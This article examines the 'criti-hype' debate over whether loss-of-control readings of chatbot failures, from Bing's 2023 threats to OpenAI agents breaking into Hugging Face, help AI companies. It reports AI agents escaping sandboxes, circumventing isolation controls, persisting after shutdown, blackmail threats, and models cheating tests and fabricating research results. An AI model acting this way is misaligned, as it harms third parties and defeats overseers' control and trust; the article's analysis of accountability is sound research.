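# The criti-hype charge: whether loss-of-control readings of chatbot failures serve AI companies

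## What criti-hype means and how it reached AI chatbots

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts the seller's inflated claims about it and turns them into warnings. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in February 2021. Since 2023, critics of the AI industry have accused people of criti-hype for seeing a misbehaving chatbot as an early sign that AI is escaping human control. The critics argue that this interpretation makes the product seem more capable, shifts blame from the firm to the machine and distracts from harm the firm is already doing. Many AI safety researchers accept that firms have been careless but deny that this carelessness settles any question about the machine itself.

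### Vinsel's essay and its first targets

Vinsel published "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" on Medium, and it later earned him an invitation to Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. He argued that technology critics who saw themselves as the industry's opponents had accepted its account of its own powers and changed only the verdict, from good to bad. His main examples were Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Both reached a large audience. Törnberg (2025) notes in *Hype, financial narratives and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism* that Zuboff's book became an international best-seller and that Barack Obama put it on his annual book list.

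The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow raised this objection slightly before the word existed, when he criticized Zuboff's thesis in Boing Boing (2020). In his summary, she held that companies had used machine learning to control people's minds so effectively that customers could no longer reward good firms and punish bad ones, which gave the companies an advantage that no breakup or consent decree could remove. Doctorow thought this gave the companies "far too much credit". He also objected that anyone who believed it would give up on antitrust law.

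Doctorow's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, published on Pluralistic in April 2022, explains how such criticism helps the seller. Google and Facebook justify charging advertisers a premium by claiming that their systems can get past a customer's judgement. A critic who blames "the algorithm" for brainwashing voters supports that claim. Obama had just done so in a speech at Stanford, and Doctorow imagined Google adding the speech to its sales literature.

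Doctorow's evidence that the claim was false was suggestive at best. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no fall in sales. Facebook enrolled 61 million users in a voter-turnout experiment without their consent, and about 280,000 more people voted than the experimenters had expected, which is under half of one percent of the number enrolled. One advertiser and one experiment cannot show how well targeted advertising works in general, and Doctorow granted that surveillance helps sellers find likely buyers. Still, his argument requires the claim to be exaggerated, because if Facebook could control minds, a critic who said so would be reporting a fact rather than spreading hype. Likewise, criticism of an AI model is hype only if it exaggerates what the model can do, and that has to be checked again for each new model.

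Doctorow also criticized the companies. He used the Facebook experiment to argue that the firm was deeply unethical as well as bad at mind control. He objected to Obama's version because it portrayed mediocre monopolists as sorcerers.

Vinsel also criticized his own profession. According to House of Ethics, he called criti-hype an "academic business model" funded by foundations, quasi-governmental bodies and the technology industry itself. In 2024, according to the summary in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he faulted academics who denounce technological harms in public but then study emerging technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, and which therefore harm hardly anyone. This second criticism fits chatbots badly, because a great many people were using them by 2024.

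### Bing in February 2023

People commonly interpret a chatbot's failure in two ways. The loss-of-control reading is that the AI system acted against its makers' intentions in a way that could become impossible to contain. The product-failure reading is that the company built, tested or released the product badly. People applied both readings to Microsoft's Bing, an early and very public case.

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology (*The new Bing*, 2023). Over the following days, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and threatened to blackmail the philosopher Seth Lazar, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. GeekWire reported that Microsoft attributed such output to long sessions of 15 or more questions. Connor Leahy,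 who ran the London safety company Conjecture, gave TIME a loss-of-control reading. "Sydney is a warning shot," he said, using the chatbot's internal codename. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treated the output as a product failure, writing in AI as Normal Technology's *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why* that "it is irresponsible of Microsoft to have released the bot in this state."

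Leahy's reasons concerned the way developers make these systems. Nobody at Microsoft wrote code that produced threats. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people approve of. Leahy thought this second step only put a smiling mask on something alien, and that an unexpected prompt could remove it. His reading relies mainly on a forecast, since he expected systems of Bing's type to become "existentially dangerous" as they grew more capable. He saw Bing as an early example and did not claim that it was itself a catastrophe in progress.

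Narayanan and Kapoor questioned why a search engine would produce the same output. They wrote that professing goals and mirroring a user's tone don't help anyone look something up, and that Microsoft could have trained Bing to do neither. Their larger subject was anthropomorphism, which means describing or treating a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or motives. They blamed the press for some of it. They conceded that many of the articles about Bing were critical, "but in this case criticism is a form of hype". This applies Vinsel's idea to a chatbot, though they didn't use his term "criti-hype". They did not want a blanket ban on human comparisons, since a user who thinks of Bing as a moody person may get better at avoiding conversations that trigger such output. They also wondered whether "anthropomorphize" had become too broad a term to be useful.

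A stronger version of the product-failure reading is that Microsoft was negligent. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, so the charge depends largely on what Microsoft could have known. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised that question in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*. His timeline began with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after 16 hours because it was producing racist messages. It ended with a complaint on Microsoft's support forum.

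Deepa Gupta, a user in India, made the complaint on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. Mollman (2023) took the title *You are irrelevant and doomed* from a reply that Gupta said a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had sent her. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had told Roose that problems of this sort would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had been testing outside the lab. The company told Semafor that trials of a chat feature on earlier models had begun in India in late 2020 (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*).

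The complaint is limited evidence. Fortune, where Mollman was writing, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta seemed to have no idea what she was describing. Nothing here shows that the people who approved the launch had read her post. But foreseeability depends on what a careful firm would have found out, and a careful firm reads the complaints on its own forum. Microsoft capped the length of conversations after the story appeared in the newspapers.

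### The pause letter

The word itself entered the chatbot debate the following month. In an open letter published on 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. One of the letter's questions was whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Narayanan and Kapoor replied within days in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

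Narayanan and Kapoor used "criti-hype" specifically for the letter's claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", which cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 in support. A letter criticising careless deployment had thus taken the vendor's test results as proof of the product's power. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that exams designed for humans are a poor measure of a model's usefulness in the world, and that the letter helped companies by "portraying them as creators of otherworldly tools". This is very close to Doctorow's case against Obama, with exam scores in place of advertising claims. Their factual point was about GPT-4, however, and later models would need a separate argument.

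Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument in the reply, which does not depend on flattery, was that fear of malicious users flooding the world with propaganda gives a company an excuse to keep its models closed. OpenAI had given that fear as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to talk about harms that had already happened. The news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles that it drafted with an automated tool, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. They thought regulation should be modeled on product safety and consumer protection, which applies the product-failure reading to policy.

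Another reply came on 31 March from the researchers behind "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. They had a particular reason to be annoyed, because the pause letter cited their paper, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Their statement was published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Timnit Gebru, one of the researchers, founded. In it they criticized "fearmongering and AI hype" but did not use Vinsel's term. They argued that language that inflates a system's abilities and describes it in human terms leads readers to imagine a sentient being behind the text. Readers then trust the text too much and credit the system with decisions that people made. The researchers wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

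DAIR's criticism added a claim that was at most marginal in Doctorow's version of the charge. Doctorow said Obama was helping Google to sell advertisements, while DAIR said the people it criticised were helping companies to escape responsibility. A warning might easily have one effect without the other, since a frightened customer can refuse to buy the product and still blame the machine. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's writers, suggested another beneficiary when she told Reuters that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind the letter, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation.

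Both replies agreed with parts of the letter. DAIR endorsed its call for watermarks on synthetic media, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that safety was among the main risks of AI.

Two months later, in May 2023, several heads of AI companies signed a short public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). This is a different accusation from Vinsel's. He had described critics who repeat a seller's boast without noticing, whereas Baker was accusing people of disguising a sales pitch. Later versions of the charge often combine the two accusations, though they call for different evidence, because Baker's is a claim about motive and Vinsel's can be true of somebody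 who is entirely sincere.

### Who tends to hold which reading

In *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe three factions in the debate. The "doomsayers" are the AI safety people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who tend towards the loss-of-control reading. The "reformers", such as Safiya Umoja Noble and Cathy O'Neil, work on discrimination, labour and corporate power, and tend towards the product-failure reading. The "warriors" care mostly about national security and competition with China. The labels are not neutral, because Schneier and Sanders side with the reformers. They quote with approval the historian David C. Brock, who calls fears of AI catastrophe "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have.

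The map is a poor guide to what any one person will say about a given incident. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote one of the most alarmed posts about Bing, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. Misalignment is a model's trained tendency to act against what its developer or user intended, a definition that doesn't assume the model has a mind. Yet Hubinger's main takeaway was how surprisingly bad Microsoft and OpenAI's fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's manner) appeared to be. He also raised what he called a scary hypothesis, that failures like these get harder to remove as models grow. A comment under the post suggested that Microsoft had taken a GPT-4 model developed in a hurry and skipped the training from human feedback altogether. If so, rushing the product would have caused the misaligned behaviour.

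Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about how AI could defeat humanity, was less alarmed by Bing than his views might suggest. When he asked whether it showed the first signs of the risks he had described, his answer was "yes and no" (Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*). He guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story from its training text and had not developed goals of its own, and that the fix might be straightforward. He was disturbed that nobody could explain the behaviour. He was also disturbed that companies might one day rush far more powerful systems to customers "in a mad dash to capture market share", a concern that a reformer could share.

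Lazar had received the blackmail threat, but in May 2023 he, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of technology come from the people who control it.

Bing sent Lazar and the other testers only text. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany whom the chatbot had labelled a potential threat, told TIME that he did not feel in personal danger, because the tool could do so little. An AI agent can do more, because it takes a series of actions, such as running code or browsing, with little human approval between steps. Since 2025 the dispute has also covered agents built on chatbot models, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

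## The case that loss-of-control readings help AI companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Much of the press coverage was about "rogue" AI. The National reported that Timnit Gebru of DAIR, writing on LinkedIn, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". In her retelling, Hugging Face had found someone using bots to exploit its security holes, and it turned out to be OpenAI. She said she would have expected somebody to go to prison, but the press was discussing rogue models, "not what OpenAI just did".

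Her post conflates three claims about the loss-of-control reading: that it makes the product look better than it is, that it shifts blame from the firm to the machine, and that it distracts from accountability. Critics make these claims in various combinations, but each has its own premises.

### What a company gains from the reading

The argument about flattery is that a story in which a model outwits the people who built it makes the model look powerful, which can raise the product's value because customers, investors and job applicants want powerful technology. Luccioni and LaCroix write in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) that proclaiming a technology able to destroy civilization "implicitly certifies its immense power". They think the problem starts with the name "artificial intelligence", and they cite Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), among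 the scholars who regard it as primarily a marketing term.

Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer at the software company Box, wrote that "both companies look great" in a post quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible. Hugging Face, the victim, could also benefit by presenting itself as a champion of open, collaborative safety.

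Some evidence suggests that the story of the break-in exaggerated the agents' skill. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that the agents took inefficient routes, repeated completed actions, produced reams of incoherent commands and covered their tracks badly. These findings cast much more doubt on the agents' skill than on their ability to carry out an attack, because they did get into another company's systems. Bode himself calls the event technically the first fully autonomous AI hack.

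The argument about blame assumes that people hold responsible whoever a story presents as the one who acted. "The model went rogue" shifts blame by presenting the model as the one who acted, which leaves less responsibility for the firm. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI was not admitting it had botched an experiment. He paraphrased its message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model", and thought it spread because journalists on deadline repeat press releases. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, combines this claim with the one about flattery. In her view, OpenAI finds it convenient to credit its models with autonomy or intent because it can then absolve itself and advertise the models at the same time.

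Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, applies the blame argument to later incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government databases. He says "rogue" means independently deciding to do something prohibited, and he sees no sign that OpenAI had prohibited hacking. On his account, the agents were unrestricted rather than rogue, and they turned to hacking when ordinary methods failed at their research task.

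His evidence that the prohibition was missing is thin. He infers it largely from the wording of a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a review that was still going on. He also infers that OpenAI wanted to see whether the agents would hack, but carelessness would explain the omission equally well. His argument also does not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet", so the models were under restrictions, though these may have been poor ones.

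Writing in The Contrarian, Meghan Houser borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for anything that lets people pass on responsibility until no one holds it. She considers superintelligent AI the ultimate example, because talk about what the technology might decide to do replaces talk about what its makers are choosing to do with it now. Houser thinks people shift blame to this unbuilt machine either by claiming that it already constrains them or by hinting that it has already arrived. She says OpenAI did the second when it called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". In her analogy, the company had aimed a weapon with the safety off but spoke as if it were announcing the discovery of a mysterious creature.

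She finds the same excuse elsewhere: companies blame "the algorithm" for misinformation, and politicians blame competition with China for the absence of AI regulation. But an excuse works only if the audience accepts it, and some people have used the loss-of-control reading against OpenAI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell blamed the company when he said that "OpenAI lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", in a speech covered in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that because no guardrail can fully contain these models, as their makers say, companies should pay for the damage however careful they were. The loss-of-control reading may still tend to shift blame away from companies, but that has to be measured, and the word "rogue" alone doesn't prove it.

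The distraction argument is that officials have limited time, so a hearing spent on whether an AI escaped leaves less time to examine what the company did. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, says that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Luccioni and LaCroix describe how that could happen through "symptomatic reductionism", the habit of interpreting a problem with institutional causes through its most visible symptom. People then treat a conflict over a company's behavior as a technical puzzle about alignment and defer to industry insiders to solve it.

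Luccioni and LaCroix also apply this to energy, water, labour and copyright. In doing so, they claim that attention to one risk reduces attention to others, an effect usually called crowding out. The narrower version concerns a single incident and the people investigating it.

### "AI model hazards"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the narrower version in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, an article that accompanied their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. When the article appeared on 3 November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the Hugging Face break-in. None of them had excused OpenAI, but the four writers worried that much of the public language around the inquiries had slipped into talk of rogue agents.

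They propose to examine the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which an enforcer can hold a company accountable. Their premise is that a model's outputs reflect no independent intent, knowledge or agency, because human decisions and processes produce them. Agents may run for a long time without anyone approving each step, but people at OpenAI set the goals and limits, so investigators should study those people's decisions.

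They count 64 days of such decisions, from when an OpenAI team first saw an agent using the internet in ways the company did not allow to when OpenAI found the last copy of a model still running. The most damaging decision was to restart the evaluations with partial fixes after OpenAI's monitoring had revealed that somebody or something had taken over an internal system with administrator's powers. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Readers can accept this account without sharing the writers' view of AI. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find the agents' behaviour scary and also report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot it, going back to late May.

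It would help OpenAI if an investigator began with the model and asked why the agents behaved as they did. The answer will involve the details of training and the messages of roughly 1,200 agents, and specialists will disagree about much of it. The company can then present the incident as novel and unanticipated, which Nguyen and colleagues call its preferred ground. Because negligence depends on foreseeability, every finding that the behaviour was strange helps the defence. An investigator who begins with the company asks who loosened the rules, who read the alert and who ordered the restart, and the answers to those questions are not mysterious.

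The public record adds to the problem. Nearly everything known about the incident comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and a report by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. That report did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, or the quality of the company's own investigation, all of which a negligence case would depend on. People who rely on the published documents will learn more about the agents than about the managers, unless an enforcer demands the company's records.

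To show that the break-in was foreseeable, the article cites a warning from OpenAI researchers at the Black Hat security conference that attackers would soon deploy collectives of agents. But the researchers gave that warning in a briefing about the incident, so, unlike the earlier alerts, it can't show what anyone foresaw beforehand. The article also says there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". OpenAI's weeks of inaction show that it didn't try very hard, so we don't know how well a serious attempt would have gone. The company found an active copy six days after it had shut the research models down, which hardly demonstrates control, though poor record-keeping might explain it.

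The argument works best as advice about which question to ask first. An investigator still has to examine the model, because OpenAI should have taken the agents' behaviour in May and June as a warning. To prove that staff ignored that warning, the investigator has to explain what the agents were doing.

Investigators can use alarming language about a model and still ask hard questions about the company. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, uses the disputed word "rogue" in the title and calls for an examination of systemic failures with a view to regulation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring agreements, lists the safety decisions that employees made at each step, and in the same sentence describes models "coordinating to escape their own confinement". These examples don't refute Nguyen and colleagues, who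 described only a risk.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The CITP writers oppose the idea that safety is a property of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had argued against it two years earlier in *AI safety is not a model property*, and Mihir Kshirsagar, one of the four CITP writers, gave them feedback on a draft. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks somebody to click on a link, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Whether its output is safe therefore depends on the setting in which somebody uses it.

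Narayanan and Kapoor also explained why people hold on to the view that safety is a property of the model. If it were, a company could test a model, declare it safe and release it, and would be liable only if that guarantee failed. They wrote that everyone would find this convenient, including the researchers whose technical methods would supply the guarantee.

The Hugging Face case supports part of this argument. Security experts told TechCrunch, as Straight Arrow also reported, that the agent might not have been able to "go rogue" without a vulnerability in the system around its test environment. With better containment, the same model might have done no damage outside OpenAI.

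However, Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, in which a person uses a model for a bad purpose. They thought their argument applied "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because solutions to their test were stored there, and nobody was using them to rob it. That looks much more like reward hacking than misuse. The 2024 argument is a good reason to examine the whole system, but it doesn't show that the model had no bad tendency of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that work on aligning models was not useless. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, took a position closer to theirs than the two titles suggest. It argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding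 system, and that choosing between them takes skill.

### Purpose, benefit and falsehood

Critics make this charge in stronger and weaker forms. Some say companies stage or frame incidents on purpose. Others say companies benefit whether or not anyone intends it, and still others say the loss-of-control reading is false. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

The accusation of purpose needs evidence of what people at the company intended. Almost nobody says outright that OpenAI staged the break-in. Bode comes close by putting "accidentally" in quotation marks and remarking that the news "coincidentally" supported Altman's claims. The known sequence of events makes staging unlikely. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew who was responsible, and a company staging a break-in for publicity would probably not have left the first announcement to the victim. According to Reuters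 reporting that Porcaro relays, OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week afterwards, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

It is much easier to argue that OpenAI framed the incident afterwards. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote of partnership with Hugging Face. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". But companies usually try to look good, and doing so is not the same as inventing an escape story to avoid blame. In its July statement, quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI disclosed that the models were running with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", meaning that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. In August it described the models' actions as "misaligned" and in the same sentence admitted to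 "reduced safeguards". A LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complained that the company seemed to think its problem was "mostly prosaic". If OpenAI had been determined to sell a story of runaway machines, it would have made the problem sound less prosaic. Early drafts and internal messages could settle what the company intended, but so far the critics have argued from published statements.

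Critics can claim that loss-of-control readings help AI companies without accusing anyone of bad faith. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that some critics want safety researchers to acknowledge that talk of existential risk helps technology companies "regardless of the validity of that concern". They list ways it might help, including publicity, recruitment, investment and influence over regulation. Safety researchers have more reason to take this version of the charge seriously than any other, because it can hold even if their warnings are correct.

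The argument still needs evidence that companies benefit overall. Bristow and colleagues list whether companies benefit as a point of disagreement, then assert a few pages later that they do. They also claim both that alarm helps large companies by bringing burdensome rules that keep out competitors and that it helps them avoid regulation of their present products. Each could be true in a particular case, but counting both regulation and its absence as gains for the company makes the claim impossible to test.

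A real test would also check whether the companies lose anything. Klingebiel suspected that OpenAI's framing was deliberate, but he also told Straight Arrow that the backlash against AI and the protests against data centres were "all self-made", because executives had spent so long telling people that the technology was dangerous and would destroy their jobs. If he is right on both points, a company can deliberately frame an incident in a way that ends up harming it.

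The third assertion, that the reading is false, is about the machine. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a careful version of it in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026). He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He accepts that today's models cheat, obscure what they are doing and game their tests, and he calls this behaviour misaligned. He blames the companies for optimising their models against crude measures such as user approval and benchmark scores. His rejection of the forecast of uncontainable machines depends on better training and monitoring, and the forecast is partly about whether companies will do that.

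Only evidence about the systems, such as logs, instructions and repeated tests under different safeguards, can show whether he is right. Who profits is irrelevant to that question, since a firm that sells burglar alarms gains from accurate burglary figures as well as from inflated ones. Likewise, proof that no OpenAI agent had ever been beyond control would not show that OpenAI had gained from the impression that one had, or had tried to create that impression.

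Critics often mix the three claims. Luccioni and LaCroix write that industry elites have "actively cultivated and weaponised" alarm, that panic about AI "inadvertently" supports the companies' story, and that the story exaggerates what the products can do. All of this may be true. But their evidence includes a series of frightening headlines and the observation that the main proponents of catastrophic risk run or finance the leading laboratories. These facts show who is raising the alarm but not their motive, and they don't help determine whether the alarm is false.

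### Harms the critics accept

The charge is compatible with thinking the incident was serious. Gebru complained that OpenAI had underplayed it. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called it a "foreseeable governance failure" and said it had shattered the premise that existing safety practices can contain frontier systems. Higgins, who denies that any agent went rogue, still calls the agents' activity and the data leaks dangerous. Bode worries about somebody using such tools to take out a power grid.

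Houser grants in The Contrarian that many people sincerely believe AI may kill everyone, and that the attack was a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It adds that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage."

Hamza Chaudhry also partly agrees with the critics, although he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter that Narayanan and Kapoor called criti-hype. He told The National to imagine a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. People would demand accountability and stronger guardrails against worse spills, he said, rather than marvel at the chemical.

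## The reply that negligence and misalignment can both be true

The chemical company in Chaudhry's comparison made something corrosive and kept it in a container that was too weak, and the spill would not have happened without both. Safety researchers often answer the criti-hype charge in the same way, by saying that a firm can be negligent and its model misaligned in the same incident (the compatibility claim).

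Casey Newton made this argument in July 2026, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He wrote that AI laboratories are responsible for how their models behave and that they do not fully control their most advanced models. He thought the Hugging Face break-in demonstrated both. Newton, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, also conceded that people who attribute intent to a model risk absolving the people who built it.

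Misalignment is a tendency of the model, while negligence concerns what the company did about it, so either can occur without the other. A careless company may be lucky enough to have a model that never exploits its security lapses, and a model may have a bad tendency that no reasonable test would have found, even if the company was careful. So even though negligence and misalignment can both be true, a particular incident may not involve both. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought OpenAI's model "was doing what it was asked", which would mean that the fault was in the instructions, not the model. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, the LessWrong post that quotes him, argues that this is harder to believe now that Reuters has reported that an agent left notes on getting free of OpenAI's internal constraints. The post also notes that nobody has linked those notes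 to the break-in.

A single fact can also count against the company and in the model's favour. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes AI catastrophe seriously, listed among the mitigating factors that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards. Those choices make OpenAI look worse, but they also make the behaviour weaker evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

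### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times. The agent attempts something it shouldn't in 1% of the runs, and the company's safeguards catch 95% of the attempts. The agent then makes 100 attempts, and 5 get through:

uncaught bad actions = runs × rate of attempts × share not caught = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

The table changes one number at a time, except in the last row. All of the figures are invented.

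| Case | Runs | Rate of attempts | Share caught | Uncaught bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 1% | 95% | 5 |
| Ten times as many runs | 100,000 | 1% | 95% | 50 |
| Better-behaved model | 10,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 0.5 on average |
| Better safeguards | 10,000 | 1% | 99% | 1 |
| No safeguards | 10,000 | 1% | 0% | 100 |
| No safeguards, but the model never tries | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

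None of the five actions in the starting case would have happened if the model had never attempted them, or if safeguards had caught every attempt. The five therefore can't be divided into those caused by misalignment and those caused by weak safeguards, and attributing them to the model doesn't reduce the number the company must answer for.

The company influences every number in the calculation. It decides how often to run the agent, builds the safeguards and staffs the monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, quotes a TIME reporter's finding that OpenAI did not by default monitor the system on which it evaluated its models. Training and instructions also affect the rate of attempts. The same post quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released in July 2026. OpenAI had seen Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate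 research results, at low rates overall, and said the problem could be more pronounced when the instructions stressed persistence.

Researchers have measured some real rates of attempts, but for cheating on tests rather than harming anyone. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that the UK's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and Sol 12.6%. Using those rates instead of the invented 1% would give 39 and 63 uncaught attempts.

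Outsiders often know only the result of the multiplication. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic checked its own tests and found 141,006 runs in which the supposedly isolated environment, or sandbox, had open access to the internet. In three of them, or about one run in 47,000, its models had broken into real companies, as Mowshowitz reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. From that figure alone, outsiders can't tell whether a model hardly ever attacks real targets or attacks them more often and usually fails. In one of the three runs, Anthropic's containment failed but the model at least partly corrected itself, stopping once it recognised that the target was real.

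The formula's main simplification is treating the three numbers as independent. A more capable model may both attempt more and evade more. If agents share what they find, one gap in the safeguards can produce hundreds of uncaught actions. The formula also counts a copied password and a disabled hospital as one bad action each.

### Blaming the company and the model together

Mowshowitz has argued at greatest length that both OpenAI's model and its conduct were at fault. In July he described failures of alignment and infrastructure (the sandbox), and called the days without human monitoring a further "colossal failure of supervision and procedure". In August he again described total failures of infrastructure and supervision, but said the failure of alignment training was the one "that matters most".

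Mowshowitz ranks alignment first partly because he thinks a model fails when it tries to attack a target it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds. He also expects containment to get harder. In the worked example, the company would catch a smaller share of attempts as models improve, so only a lower rate of attempts would help for long. As evidence, he cites an anonymous OpenAI employee who said the company always tries to patch its sandboxes but cannot patch everything "a creative AI can do".

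The repeated escapes are weaker evidence for this forecast than he suggests. The post also quotes Khlaaf, who pointed out that OpenAI had let the models connect to a service for downloading software, so the environment was never sealed. Mowshowitz grants in his first post on the break-in that cutting the test machines off from every network would have made the escape much harder, and that OpenAI had avoided doing so because it was inconvenient and expensive. The escapes therefore show how well containment worked with the precautions OpenAI was willing to take. Better containment might hold for longer, but the escapes don't show whether it would hold against a much more capable model.

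The policy analyst Samuel Hammond had called OpenAI "unbelievably negligent" because staff could have read everything the model did. Mowshowitz objected only to "unbelievably", writing that people make stupid mistakes all the time, so a safety plan that works only if everyone is competent does not work. Critics tend to offer carelessness as the alternative to a loss of control, but Mowshowitz thinks it is one of the ways in which people will lose control. A critic could answer that companies make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost them money. Mowshowitz would probably agree, since he wants somebody to be strictly liable for the damage an agent does, however careful they were.

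Chaudhry's comparison to a corrosive chemical, made to The National, places more responsibility on the company. A chemical's corrosiveness is usually a reason to demand a stronger container, not an excuse for a weak one. But a chemical doesn't search for weak points in its tank, and its maker can measure how fast it corrodes steel before choosing a tank. An AI company has less reliable measurements and something harder to contain. That makes it worse to run the model carelessly, but it also means that strong enough containment may not be available.

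Some people who don't expect catastrophe also argue that negligence and misalignment can both be true. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, trace the danger to the unsolved problem of making models follow their instructions and call the companies' testing procedures "dangerously inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm". The experts Booth (2026) interviewed for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* found gaps in security and monitoring as well as alignment. IAPS's policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also identifies both kinds of problem and predicts more significant incidents.

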